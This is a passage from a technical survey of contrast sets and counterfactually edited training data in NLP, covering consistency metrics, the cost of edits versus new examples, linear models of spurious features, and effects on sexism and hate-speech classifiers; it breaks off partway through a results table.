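| MATRES | 401 / 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | |
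| Quoref | 700 / 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| UD English | 150 / 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | |
| ROPES | 974 / 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
| MC-TACO | 646 / 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | |

Every model did worse on the edited examples, with losses from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder or more ambiguous, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 original examples and as many edited ones per dataset, and nobody answered questions they had written. Their scores fell by three points or less on IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and ROPES. On Quoref, where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so part of the model's loss there probably comes from harder questions. The researchers did not run this check on DROP, where the model's loss was largest.

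Gardner and colleagues reused the 2019 BERT setup for film reviews, so their experts' edits can be compared with the crowd's. BERT trained on 19,000 reviews had scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the crowd's revisions. In the new test, it scored nearly the same on the originals but only 84.2% on the experts' revisions. The expert edits were apparently somewhat harder, perhaps because the experts were less inclined to fill a review with words like "great". In one expert edit, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end becomes "extremely amused" and "quite happy", while the sentence about the film's bad press stays in.

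BERT got both versions of a review right in 77.8% of pairs, and its separate scores on the two versions imply that it got exactly one right in nearly all the others. Since the two versions have opposite labels, it must have given both the same label in about 22% of pairs. The parser made this kind of error far more often, getting exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs and both right in 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it hardly used the content of the phrase. Given "demanded talks with", it tended to attach "with" to whichever word it generally favored, regardless of what followed. A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on a standard test, where such cases are too rare to affect the result much.

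A low consistency score does not always mean this, however, because a model that is often wrong will rarely get a whole set right. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, suggest comparing a model with others of equal accuracy whose correct answers are scattered at random. For $n$ pairs and $a$ correct answers in total, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are fully correct is

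$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose which $a$ of the $2n$ examples are right. In the numerator, the first factor counts the ways to choose the $c$ complete pairs, the second counts the ways to spread the remaining correct answers over other pairs, one to each, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which example in each of those pairs is right. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for all values up to the model's actual $c$, so a value near 100% means that scattering the correct answers at random would rarely complete more pairs.

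The parser and the ROPES model had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but Johnson and Marasović put their relative consistency at about 0% and 97.8%. A rough calculation shows why. If correct answers were scattered at random, the share of pairs with both answers correct would be close to the square of the accuracy. The parser's accuracy averaged 55.3% over both versions, so its expected consistency was about 31%, far above the actual figure. The ROPES model's accuracy averaged 40.1%, so its expected consistency was about 16%, slightly below the actual figure, which suggests that its frequent failures did not come from ignoring the edits. The calculation wrongly treats all examples as equally hard, but allowing for the parser's lower accuracy on edited sentences would change its expected consistency by less than a percentage point.

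Consistency scores also depend on the size of the sets. A model that gets each example right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, gets every example right in 64% of pairs but 26% of sets of six. BoolQ's sets have nearly six members on average, so consistency scores on BoolQ are not comparable with those on IMDb.

Failing a contrast set shows that a model gets the task wrong somewhere near the original example, but passing is much weaker evidence that it gets the task right there. Editors cannot write and label every variant of a text, so a model may succeed on the two or three they thought of and fail on the next. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", and note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. They made all ten of their own sets for existing datasets, but they recommend publishing contrast sets together with a new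 dataset, since people who write them years later know how existing models fail and may let that influence their edits.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved greatly since 2020, but their consistency on these tests has improved less than one might expect. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) ran OpenAI's o3-mini on the DROP contrast set. It scored 84.3 on the originals and passed 53.5% of the sets, compared with 39.0% for the best system tested in 2020. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, passed only 35.5%, though the 2020 system had been designed specifically for DROP. On a small sample of questions with an added reasoning step, GPT-4o passed 34% of pairs and o3-mini 60%.

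Gill and colleagues also used CondaQA, a 2022 dataset about negation that included contrast sets from the start. Each question goes with four versions of a passage: the original, one that expresses the negation differently, one that changes what is negated, and one that removes the negation. People answered correctly for all four versions 81.6% of the time, o3-mini 45.9% and Llama 48.5%. These figures come from asking about all the versions in a single conversation. When they used a separate conversation for each passage, o3-mini fell to 40.3% and Llama to 36.2%, so having all the versions in one conversation evidently helped the models distinguish them.

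Both models date from around the start of 2025 and are well behind the best of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applies a similar rule to newer models. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got all four prompts right across repeated runs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so text alone is less of a problem than the average suggests. Unlike the contrast sets of 2020, this benchmark used models to choose its starting prompts. Each family grew from a prompt that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries.

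### Pricing an edit against a new question

A test set of a few hundred examples is small enough for researchers to write themselves. Training data has to be larger, and the resources spent on each edit could instead go toward a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions from Google searches paired with Wikipedia paragraphs.

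The researchers expanded about 4,000 BoolQ questions into 17,000. Crowd workers saw a question, its paragraph and its answer, and changed the question so that the answer flipped, adding or removing at most four terms. They kept revising until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, though the model did not have to be wrong. Three other workers then answered each new question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph", and the researchers removed questions that had no clear majority or that the paragraph did not settle. Because these workers could see all the variants of a question together, another round of annotators answered each one on its own, and the researchers dropped those on which annotators disagreed. The resulting dataset consists of clusters, each with an original question and several edits, usually with both answers represented.

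To compare costs, Khashabi and colleagues set the price of a new question at 1 and that of an edit at $r$. A cluster of $c$ questions contains one new question and $c-1$ edits, so $C$ clusters require a budget of

$$b = (1 + (c-1)\,r)\,C$$

Suppose the budget would pay for 1,500 new questions, each cluster has an original and three edits, and an edit costs a third as much as a new question. One cluster then costs as much as $1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$ new questions. The budget covers 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. But only 750 of them are originals, half as many as without editing, and the rest repeat most of an original's wording.

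| Cost ratio $r$ | Cost of a cluster of four | Clusters for $b = 1{,}500$ | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |

They trained RoBERTa-large on samples of this kind and compared it with the same model trained on 1,500 questions from separate clusters. They tested both on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast set, 260 yes/no questions from another reading dataset, MultiRC, and BoolQ's own test set. In their abstract, they report that at a cost ratio of 0.6 the gain was 9% on the contrast set and 4.5% on MultiRC, with no loss on BoolQ. A caption in the same paper gives the gain at that ratio as 3% to 5%, so the exact size is uncertain. At a ratio of one third, they estimate gains of about 10% and 5%. With only 260 questions, chance can easily move an accuracy score by two or three points, so the MultiRC result is suggestive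 at best.

When an edit costs as much as a new question, the advantage of editing nearly disappears. With 3,700 questions in total, cluster size, from one question to four, made no difference on two of the three tests. When edits were free, they always helped, and accuracy with 1,000 clusters rose as the clusters grew from one question to four. An edit is therefore worth about as much as a new question, so the choice between them depends on their price. Editing may still be the best choice where new examples are unavailable, for example when there are only a few real user questions to start from.

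Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They assumed a new question would cost $0.60, a typical rate for such work, but did not measure this. BoolQ is little help in estimating that cost because its questions came from searches people had already typed into a search engine.

### Whether editing saves time

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured annotation time directly for NLI. Nineteen professional annotators produced five training sets of 8,500 examples each. For the basic version, they followed the SNLI procedure, writing three hypotheses per premise in empty text boxes, with premises taken from Wikipedia. Two other versions gave them text to edit in the boxes, a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence found by a search program in the other. Of the remaining two versions,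 one used whole paragraphs as premises and the other asked for hypotheses that fit one premise and not another.

The researchers expected annotators to work faster with text already in the boxes, but they did not. Under all five procedures, a premise took three to four minutes, or a little over a minute per hypothesis where there were three to write. Typing is evidently a small part of the work compared with reading the premise and thinking of something that is true, false or undecided given that premise. This suggests a cost ratio close to 1. However, the annotators started from a sentence without a suitable label and had to turn it into three different hypotheses, which may be harder than reversing a finished example that someone else has already labeled.

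Editing did reduce artifacts. RoBERTa models given only the hypotheses were right 57.9% of the time on the basic dataset but 40.4% on the dataset in which annotators edited a copy of the premise, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. In the basic set, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. The edited set had no cue that strong. Its word most closely tied to a label was "years", which was associated with neutral hypotheses.

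The edited datasets had fewer artifacts but were not better for training. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then fine-tuned it on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average score was 67.3 without any NLI training, 72.2 with the basic dataset, and 69.6 and 70.3 with the two edited ones. XLNet, another pretrained model, showed the same order with smaller gaps. The annotators did the tasks one after another and received feedback throughout, which if anything should have helped the later, edited versions. The researchers suspect that starting from an empty text box encourages creativity that makes the data better for training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

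Comparing equal numbers of examples is fair only if the examples take equal time to produce, as they roughly did here. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) instead fixed the annotators' time and let the number of examples vary. They tested a different shortcut, having people only label sentence pairs proposed by a program, and found that it did not beat writing examples from scratch either.

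### Edited sentence pairs as training data

None of this tested the 2019 sentence pairs themselves on outside data. Huang and colleagues did so with three training sets:

- the 8,300 original and revised pairs from 2019,
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times over,
- the 1,700 originals from the 2019 collection, without their revisions.

They fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa on each training set in 20 runs and tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task. MNLI's premises come from ten kinds of text, such as government documents, while SNLI's are all photo captions. Models trained on the augmented data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, so the revisions helped about as much as the same number of unedited examples would have.

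On tests built to expose particular weaknesses, models trained on the augmented data again performed mostly like those trained on ordinary pairs. The exception was a test that appends "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis. The addition doesn't affect whether the hypothesis follows, but it misleads a model that takes negation as a sign of contradiction. Here the models trained on augmented data did worse than those trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues speculate that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This is plausible, since "no" was among the words that workers inserted most often when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction. Collecting more edits does not help if the editors share a habit. The researchers suggest that experts might tell crowd workers which shortcuts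 to work against, much as the experts who wrote contrast sets did for themselves.

They also counted the distinct word sequences in each training set, as a measure of variety.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 original and revised | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
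| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

Adding the revisions made the dataset nearly five times as large but only doubled the number of four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500. An equally large set of ordinary pairs contained 60,200. By this count, each revision added a little over half as much new wording as a fresh example would have, because the edits were meant to be minimal. The augmented data still matched the ordinary pairs on MNLI, which is somewhat surprising. The contrast between the versions may have made up for some of the missing variety, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the contrast from that of the reduced variety.

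### Why the conclusions differ

Khashabi and colleagues recommend editing as a way to build training sets, while Huang and colleagues see "no obvious value" in it under current crowdsourcing methods. Their measurements differ much less than their conclusions. With the same number of examples, both found edited and new examples about equally useful on outside data. Khashabi and colleagues held the budget fixed and assumed that edits cost less than new examples, so their edited training sets were larger. Huang and colleagues held the number of examples fixed and used timings from Bowman and colleagues to argue that edits would cost as much as new examples. Huang and colleagues also describe the equal-cost result on BoolQ as "similar to worse performance", while Khashabi and colleagues call the same models "competitive".

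The cost of an edit relative to a new example probably depends on the task. Someone who has read a long paragraph can change a few words of a question quickly, while writing a new question requires finding another fact to ask about. In NLI, the premise is a single sentence and annotators usually write three hypotheses for each one they read, so editing saves less time. None of these studies timed the same annotators both editing labeled examples and writing new ones, which a reliable cost ratio would require.

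The measured benefit of edits also depends on the test. The larger gain on BoolQ was on a contrast set, which consists of edited questions, so the training data resembled the test in form. Such a test may be relevant to people who expect their model to face small variations of familiar inputs. MNLI contains no edited examples, and doing well on it requires broad coverage of language, which minimal edits do the least to improve.

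Kaushik and colleagues' paired film reviews helped on outside data, while sentence pairs from the same collection gave no such advantage on MNLI. Cost does not explain the difference, because the review experiments also held the number of texts fixed. The models differed: the sentence-pair experiment used RoBERTa, which is stronger than any of the five classifiers used for reviews. The edits also differed, since reversing a long review usually means changing several phrases, while changing one word can change a sentence pair's label.

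## Explaining the mixed results, 2020 to 2024

Two groups of researchers used linear models small enough to solve by hand to explain why edited data helps only in some cases. In one model, an edit can reduce the weight on a spurious feature, and in the other it can also reduce the weight on a robust feature that the editor happened to leave unchanged. Later studies found both effects in classifiers for sexism and hate speech, and some researchers tried changing the training procedure to make better use of the pairs of original and edited texts.

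### Why a classifier uses a spurious feature

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur, Hovy and Lipton describe a text by two numbers, a robust feature $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$. Both depend on a hidden common cause $z$, but only $x_1$ affects the label $y$:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_y$$

The $u$ terms are independent random noise. In a film review, $x_1$ could stand for words of opinion and $x_2$ for words about genre. The hidden cause might be a small budget, if low-budget films are more likely to be horror films and to be bad.

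Linear regression predicts $y$ from the two features by choosing the weights that give the smallest squared error:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)^2}$$

The formula for $\beta_2$ is the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged. Suppose that $a = b = c = 1$ and that $z$ and each noise term have variance 1. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with $y$ are 2 and 1. This gives

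$$\beta_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1}{2 \cdot 2 - 1} = 1, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2}{2 \cdot 2 - 1} = 0$$

So the regression ignores genre, even though genre is correlated with the label.

This changes if the regression sees $x_1$ only through a noisy measurement. Noise with variance 1.5 raises the variance of the measured feature from 2 to 3.5 and leaves the covariances as they were:

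$$\beta_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1}{3.5 \cdot 2 - 1} = 0.5, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{3.5 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2}{3.5 \cdot 2 - 1} = 0.25$$

The robust feature's weight has halved, and the spurious feature's weight has risen because that feature carries information about $z$, which helps compensate for the information lost to noise. As the noise grows without limit, $\beta_1$ approaches 0 and $\beta_2$ approaches 0.5.

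When an editor changes $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone, the covariances of $x_2$ with $x_1$ and with $y$ both become 0, so $\beta_2$ is 0 however noisy the measurement is. If $x_1$ keeps its variance of 2, $\beta_1$ rises slightly, to 0.57.

The words of a review contain no measurement error, but the researchers argue that a network trained on a limited number of texts represents them imperfectly, which has a similar effect. They present this as an analogy and call their analysis speculative.

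In this model the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive. The researchers also analyze an "anticausal" version, in which the label is the writer's opinion and causes the words. In that version the regression uses genre even without measurement noise, because the words are only an imperfect sign of the opinion. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, the weights are 0.625 for the robust feature and 0.125 for the spurious one.

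In the causal version, the editor intervenes on the robust feature. In the anticausal version, the researchers intervene on the label, and the editor writes the review that the same person would have written about the same film had they formed the opposite opinion. In both versions, the spurious feature loses its weight as long as the editor changes nothing else.

### Replacing words with noise

The model also predicts the effect of damaging parts of the training text. Adding noise to the robust feature shifts weight to the spurious one, and adding noise to the spurious feature shifts some of it back. In the worked example with noisy measurement, adding noise of variance 2 to $x_2$ changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.25 to about 0.54 and 0.12. If the words that editors changed correspond to $x_1$, replacing them with random words should do the most harm to performance on data from other sources.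 Replacing the remaining words should do less harm there and might help.

The researchers tested this by replacing a growing share of either group with random words and retraining the classifier each time. They used the 2019 film reviews and Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, which have highlighted phrases. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all the words in a group. Longformer is a model related to BERT for long texts.

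| Classifier | Words marked by people | Marked words replaced: film reviews / Yelp | Other words replaced: film reviews / Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | −11 / −28.7 | −10 / +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 / −31.4 | −16.1 / −13.6 |
| SVM | highlighted | −11 / −16.9 | −17.3 / −14.6 |
| Longformer | highlighted | −14 / −26.4 | −17.3 / +3.9 |

In every row, replacing the marked words hurt accuracy more on Yelp than on film reviews, and replacing the other words hurt it less. On Yelp, the SVM trained without the edited words fell from 79.9% to about 51%, which is no better than guessing. Replacing the unmarked words did less harm on Yelp than replacing the marked ones, even though unmarked words make up most of a review. It raised accuracy there in only two of the four cases, and only slightly, but the direction of the results fits the model well.

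The NLI version of the experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on SNLI pairs in which annotators had highlighted at least ten words. Replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% on SNLI and from 75.6% to 53.3% on one half of MNLI's development set. Replacing the other words lowered it only to 85.4% and 70.8%. But a sentence pair with ten highlighted words often has few other words, so this largely compares replacing most of a text with replacing a little of it.

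The researchers also chose the words automatically, using either a network's attention weights or the gradients of its output. The results no longer followed the predicted pattern. People's markings evidently contained information that these two methods did not capture.

### Automatic style transfer

The same researchers tested whether a program could replace the human editors. They used four style-transfer systems from 2017 to 2020 to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The systems worked best on short inputs, so the researchers fed them one sentence at a time, cut off anything beyond 30 tokens, and joined the results into whole reviews.

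The table compares classifiers trained on human-edited pairs, on originals with style-transferred copies, and on 3,400 originals. The style-transfer results are from the best of the four systems in each case.

| Test data | Training data | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | human pairs | 79.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| | style transfer | 74.3 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 78.4 |
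| | originals | 74.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | human pairs | 66.8 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 82.8 |
| | style transfer | 62.8 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 79.3 |
| | originals | 63.1 | 63.7 | 50.7 | 72.6 |
| Yelp | human pairs | 85.6 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 86.6 |
| | style transfer | 81.3 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 84.7 |
| | originals | 81.9 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 84.3 |

The human pairs gave the best result in all twelve comparisons. According to the paper, style transfer often did better than the same number of original reviews, but this happened in only 8 of the 48 cases it reports, six of them on Twitter. On Amazon, no system beat the originals with any classifier. An automatic edit that leaves the sentiment unchanged puts a wrong label into the training data, and one that changes the subject matter as well as the sentiment no longer isolates what determines the label. The style transfer systems were much weaker than the language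 models that researchers later used as editors, so the comparison provides little evidence about automatic editing in general.

### Edits that miss some of the evidence

Huang and colleagues found no benefit from the edited sentence pairs, which is puzzling if editing removes the weight on spurious features. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that the editors left too many robust features unchanged.

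They illustrate this with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction, but so would changing "two" to "three". If editors only ever change the verb, the number appears equally often under both labels. A model that counts words would then give the number no weight, as it would a genre word.

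Joshi and He formalize the idea with a model of the anticausal kind. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature has variance 1 around an average of $y$ times a fixed number. Let $\mu$ be the list of these numbers for the features that predict the label. Linear regression then gives those features the weights

$$w = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares in the list. The researchers set this sum to 1 for the robust features and 1 for the spurious ones. Without any edits, all the features predict the label and the weights are $\mu/3$. The ideal model uses only the robust features, with weights $\mu/2$.

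A complete edit changes every robust feature to the value it would typically have under the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then occur equally under both labels, so regression gives them no weight and recovers the ideal model exactly. If an edit changes only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones also lose their weight.

Take two equally informative robust features, each contributing 0.5 to the sum, and one spurious feature. Editors change only the first robust feature.

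| Training data | Edited robust feature | Unedited robust feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Originals and incomplete edits | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Originals and complete edits | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

To compare the models, Joshi and He use test data in which the spurious feature has become pure noise, and measure the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's. The model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. They conclude that incomplete edits are worse than no edits if the edited features' share of the sum, $m$, satisfies

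$$m < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

By their formula, editing one of two equal features gives an error of 1/3, twice that of not editing at all.

The published proof contains a slip, however. It leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features, which are correlated because both depend on the label. With that term restored, the error for incomplete edits is

$$\frac{1 - m}{2(1 + m)}$$

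and the threshold falls from 0.767 to 0.5. In the example with two equal features, editing one of them gives an error of exactly 1/6, so it neither helps nor hurts. Editing one of three equal features gives 1/4, which is still worse than no editing. The main conclusion therefore survives, but editors need to cover half of the robust evidence, and not three quarters of it, before their work pays off.

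The threshold also depends on the test. If the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label at test time instead of being noise, the model trained without edits would have an error of 7/18, and incomplete edits would help once $m$ exceeded 1/8. The same edited dataset can therefore improve results on a test where the spurious feature points to the wrong label and worsen them on one where it is noise.

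### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He then looked for this effect in real data. They used rules to sort the 2019 sentence pairs and the BoolQ questions of Khashabi and colleagues by perturbation type, the kind of change an edit makes. A negation edit adds or removes a word such as "not", and a quantifier edit changes a number or a word of quantity. A lexical edit replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". Insertions and deletions only add or remove words. The broadest type, "resemantic", replaces a short phrase, such as "saw" with "had just met", and leaves the surrounding structure unchanged.

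For NLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one type, then tested it on edited pairs of every type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
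| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits by 4.5 points and lowered it on all the other types. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it by more than 14 points on negation, although the negation test had only 80 examples. Training on resemantic edits carried over better to other types, probably because replacing a phrase can include replacing a word.

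The paper's appendix weakens this result considerably. In it, Joshi and He average over five random draws of the training data instead of one. Models trained on lexical or resemantic edits then beat those trained on ordinary pairs on all six tests, and only models trained on insertions still did worse, on four of the six. In another version, where revisions made up 10% of a training set of 7,000, accuracy on edit types missing from the training data stayed within three points of the baseline. The harm from narrow edits seems real for insertions, but it depends on how much other data is in the training set.

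The BoolQ results also vary with the kind of edit. Replacing 683 of the 9,427 training questions with lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits from 65.8% to 77.4% and also raised accuracy on every other type of edit. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation edits from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered accuracy on lexical and resemantic edits by two to three points.

Using more types of edit also helped on outside data. Joshi and He started with a training set containing only insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, and with all types included it was higher than with ordinary pairs. Part of the rise may have come from having fewer insertions, since that type carried over worst.

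Edited pairs gave better results than ordinary SNLI pairs up to about 2,000 examples, but worse results beyond that. With BoolQ, edited questions were about as good as ordinary ones at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions made the results worse. The researchers infer that new edits mostly repeat the kinds of change already in the collection, while new original examples keep adding other robust features.

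The results also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on the full set of edited pairs, compared with 59.7% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with the edited pairs and 73.8% with the ordinary ones. A model with better pretraining may already use robust features that are rare in the ordinary data, and so have less to gain from edits that highlight a few of them.

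### Biases that editing strengthens

Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He confirmed this by counting. Among hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradictions were already the largest group in the original data, and their share rose when the revisions were included.

The models learned this pattern. On the test that appends "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on edited ones. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary pairs and 55.7% with edited ones.

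Word overlap is another known shortcut. A hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is often entailed by it, but "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer". Minimal editing tends to produce such overlap, and the share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% overlap was higher in the edited data than in the originals. This difference did not show up in accuracy, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the relevant part of HANS, a test built around this shortcut.

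### Sexism and hate speech

In sentiment analysis, words such as "terrible" are reasonable evidence of the label in nearly any text. Detecting sexism and hate speech is harder, because the words editors change most readily often name a group of people. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied both tasks alongside sentiment. In one edit, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport", which is no longer sexist.

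They trained BERT and logistic regression, a linear classifier, on originals alone and on sets of the same size in which revisions replaced some of the originals. The test sets contained no edited text. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 is lower when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Each cell gives the score for training on originals alone, then the score for training with edited data.

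| Task | Classifier | Same source as training | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

Training on edited data lowered every score on the familiar source but raised every score on the unfamiliar one, as one would expect if the classifiers had stopped using patterns that hold only in the original collection. The word weights in logistic regression also suggest this. The twenty most important words without edits included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism, while more of the top twenty with edits were emotional words, gendered words and slurs.

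Sen and colleagues also compared "construct-driven" edits, which act directly on what the classifier is meant to detect, with more general ones, such as adding a negation. Construct-driven edits changed a gendered word in the sexism data and a term for a group in the hate speech data. They made up 79% of the sexism edits. Construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, while a mixture of both kinds worked best for hate speech. A program sorted the edits using word lists, and it was right in 89 of the 100 pairs checked.

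However, a gendered word is not in itself evidence of sexism. When an editor makes a sexist post harmless by removing "females", the word appears only in the sexist version, so the pair strengthens the link between the word and the sexist label. A classifier trained on many such pairs may flag harmless posts about women, including posts by people describing abuse they have suffered.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this. They took tweets from other sources, selecting those that contain gendered words or terms for groups. They also used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases that includes many harmless uses of such terms. In the table, false alarms are the percentage of harmless posts that the classifier flagged, and missed posts are the percentage of sexist or hateful posts that it did not flag. The figure for originals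 again comes first.

| Test | Classifier | False alarms | Missed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| | Logistic regression | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 |
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| | Logistic regression | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |
| | Logistic regression | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
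| | Logistic regression | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 |

False alarms rose in seven of the eight comparisons, but missed posts fell in all eight, so the overall scores still improved. A classifier that had become more likely to flag any post would produce much the same figures. But on HateCheck, BERT models trained only on construct-driven edits had the highest false alarm rates for both tasks, which suggests that the edited words are at least partly responsible for the false alarms.

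The exception is BERT's detection of hate speech on HateCheck, where false alarms fell by two thirds. Sen and colleagues found that the posts only the model trained on edited data got right included friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits change an emotional word, which may have taught the model to consider the attitude toward a group. A mixture of edit types also reduced false alarms on HateCheck without lowering the overall score. Varied edits thus helped here for much the same reason as in NLI.

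### Using the pairing during training

Ordinary training treats each original and revision as a separate example, so it loses the information about which texts are paired. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses that information to train the classifier's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the output fastest. For a negative review, the gradient should point toward the positive version.

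Let $x$ be the vector that represents a negative review, $x'$ the vector for its positive partner, and $g$ the gradient of the "positive" score at $x$. The method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x' - x)}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the edit. The penalty is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Computing the penalty requires two extra backward passes for each batch.

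The researchers tested the method on the 2019 data with simple networks. As a control, they applied the same penalty to randomly matched texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
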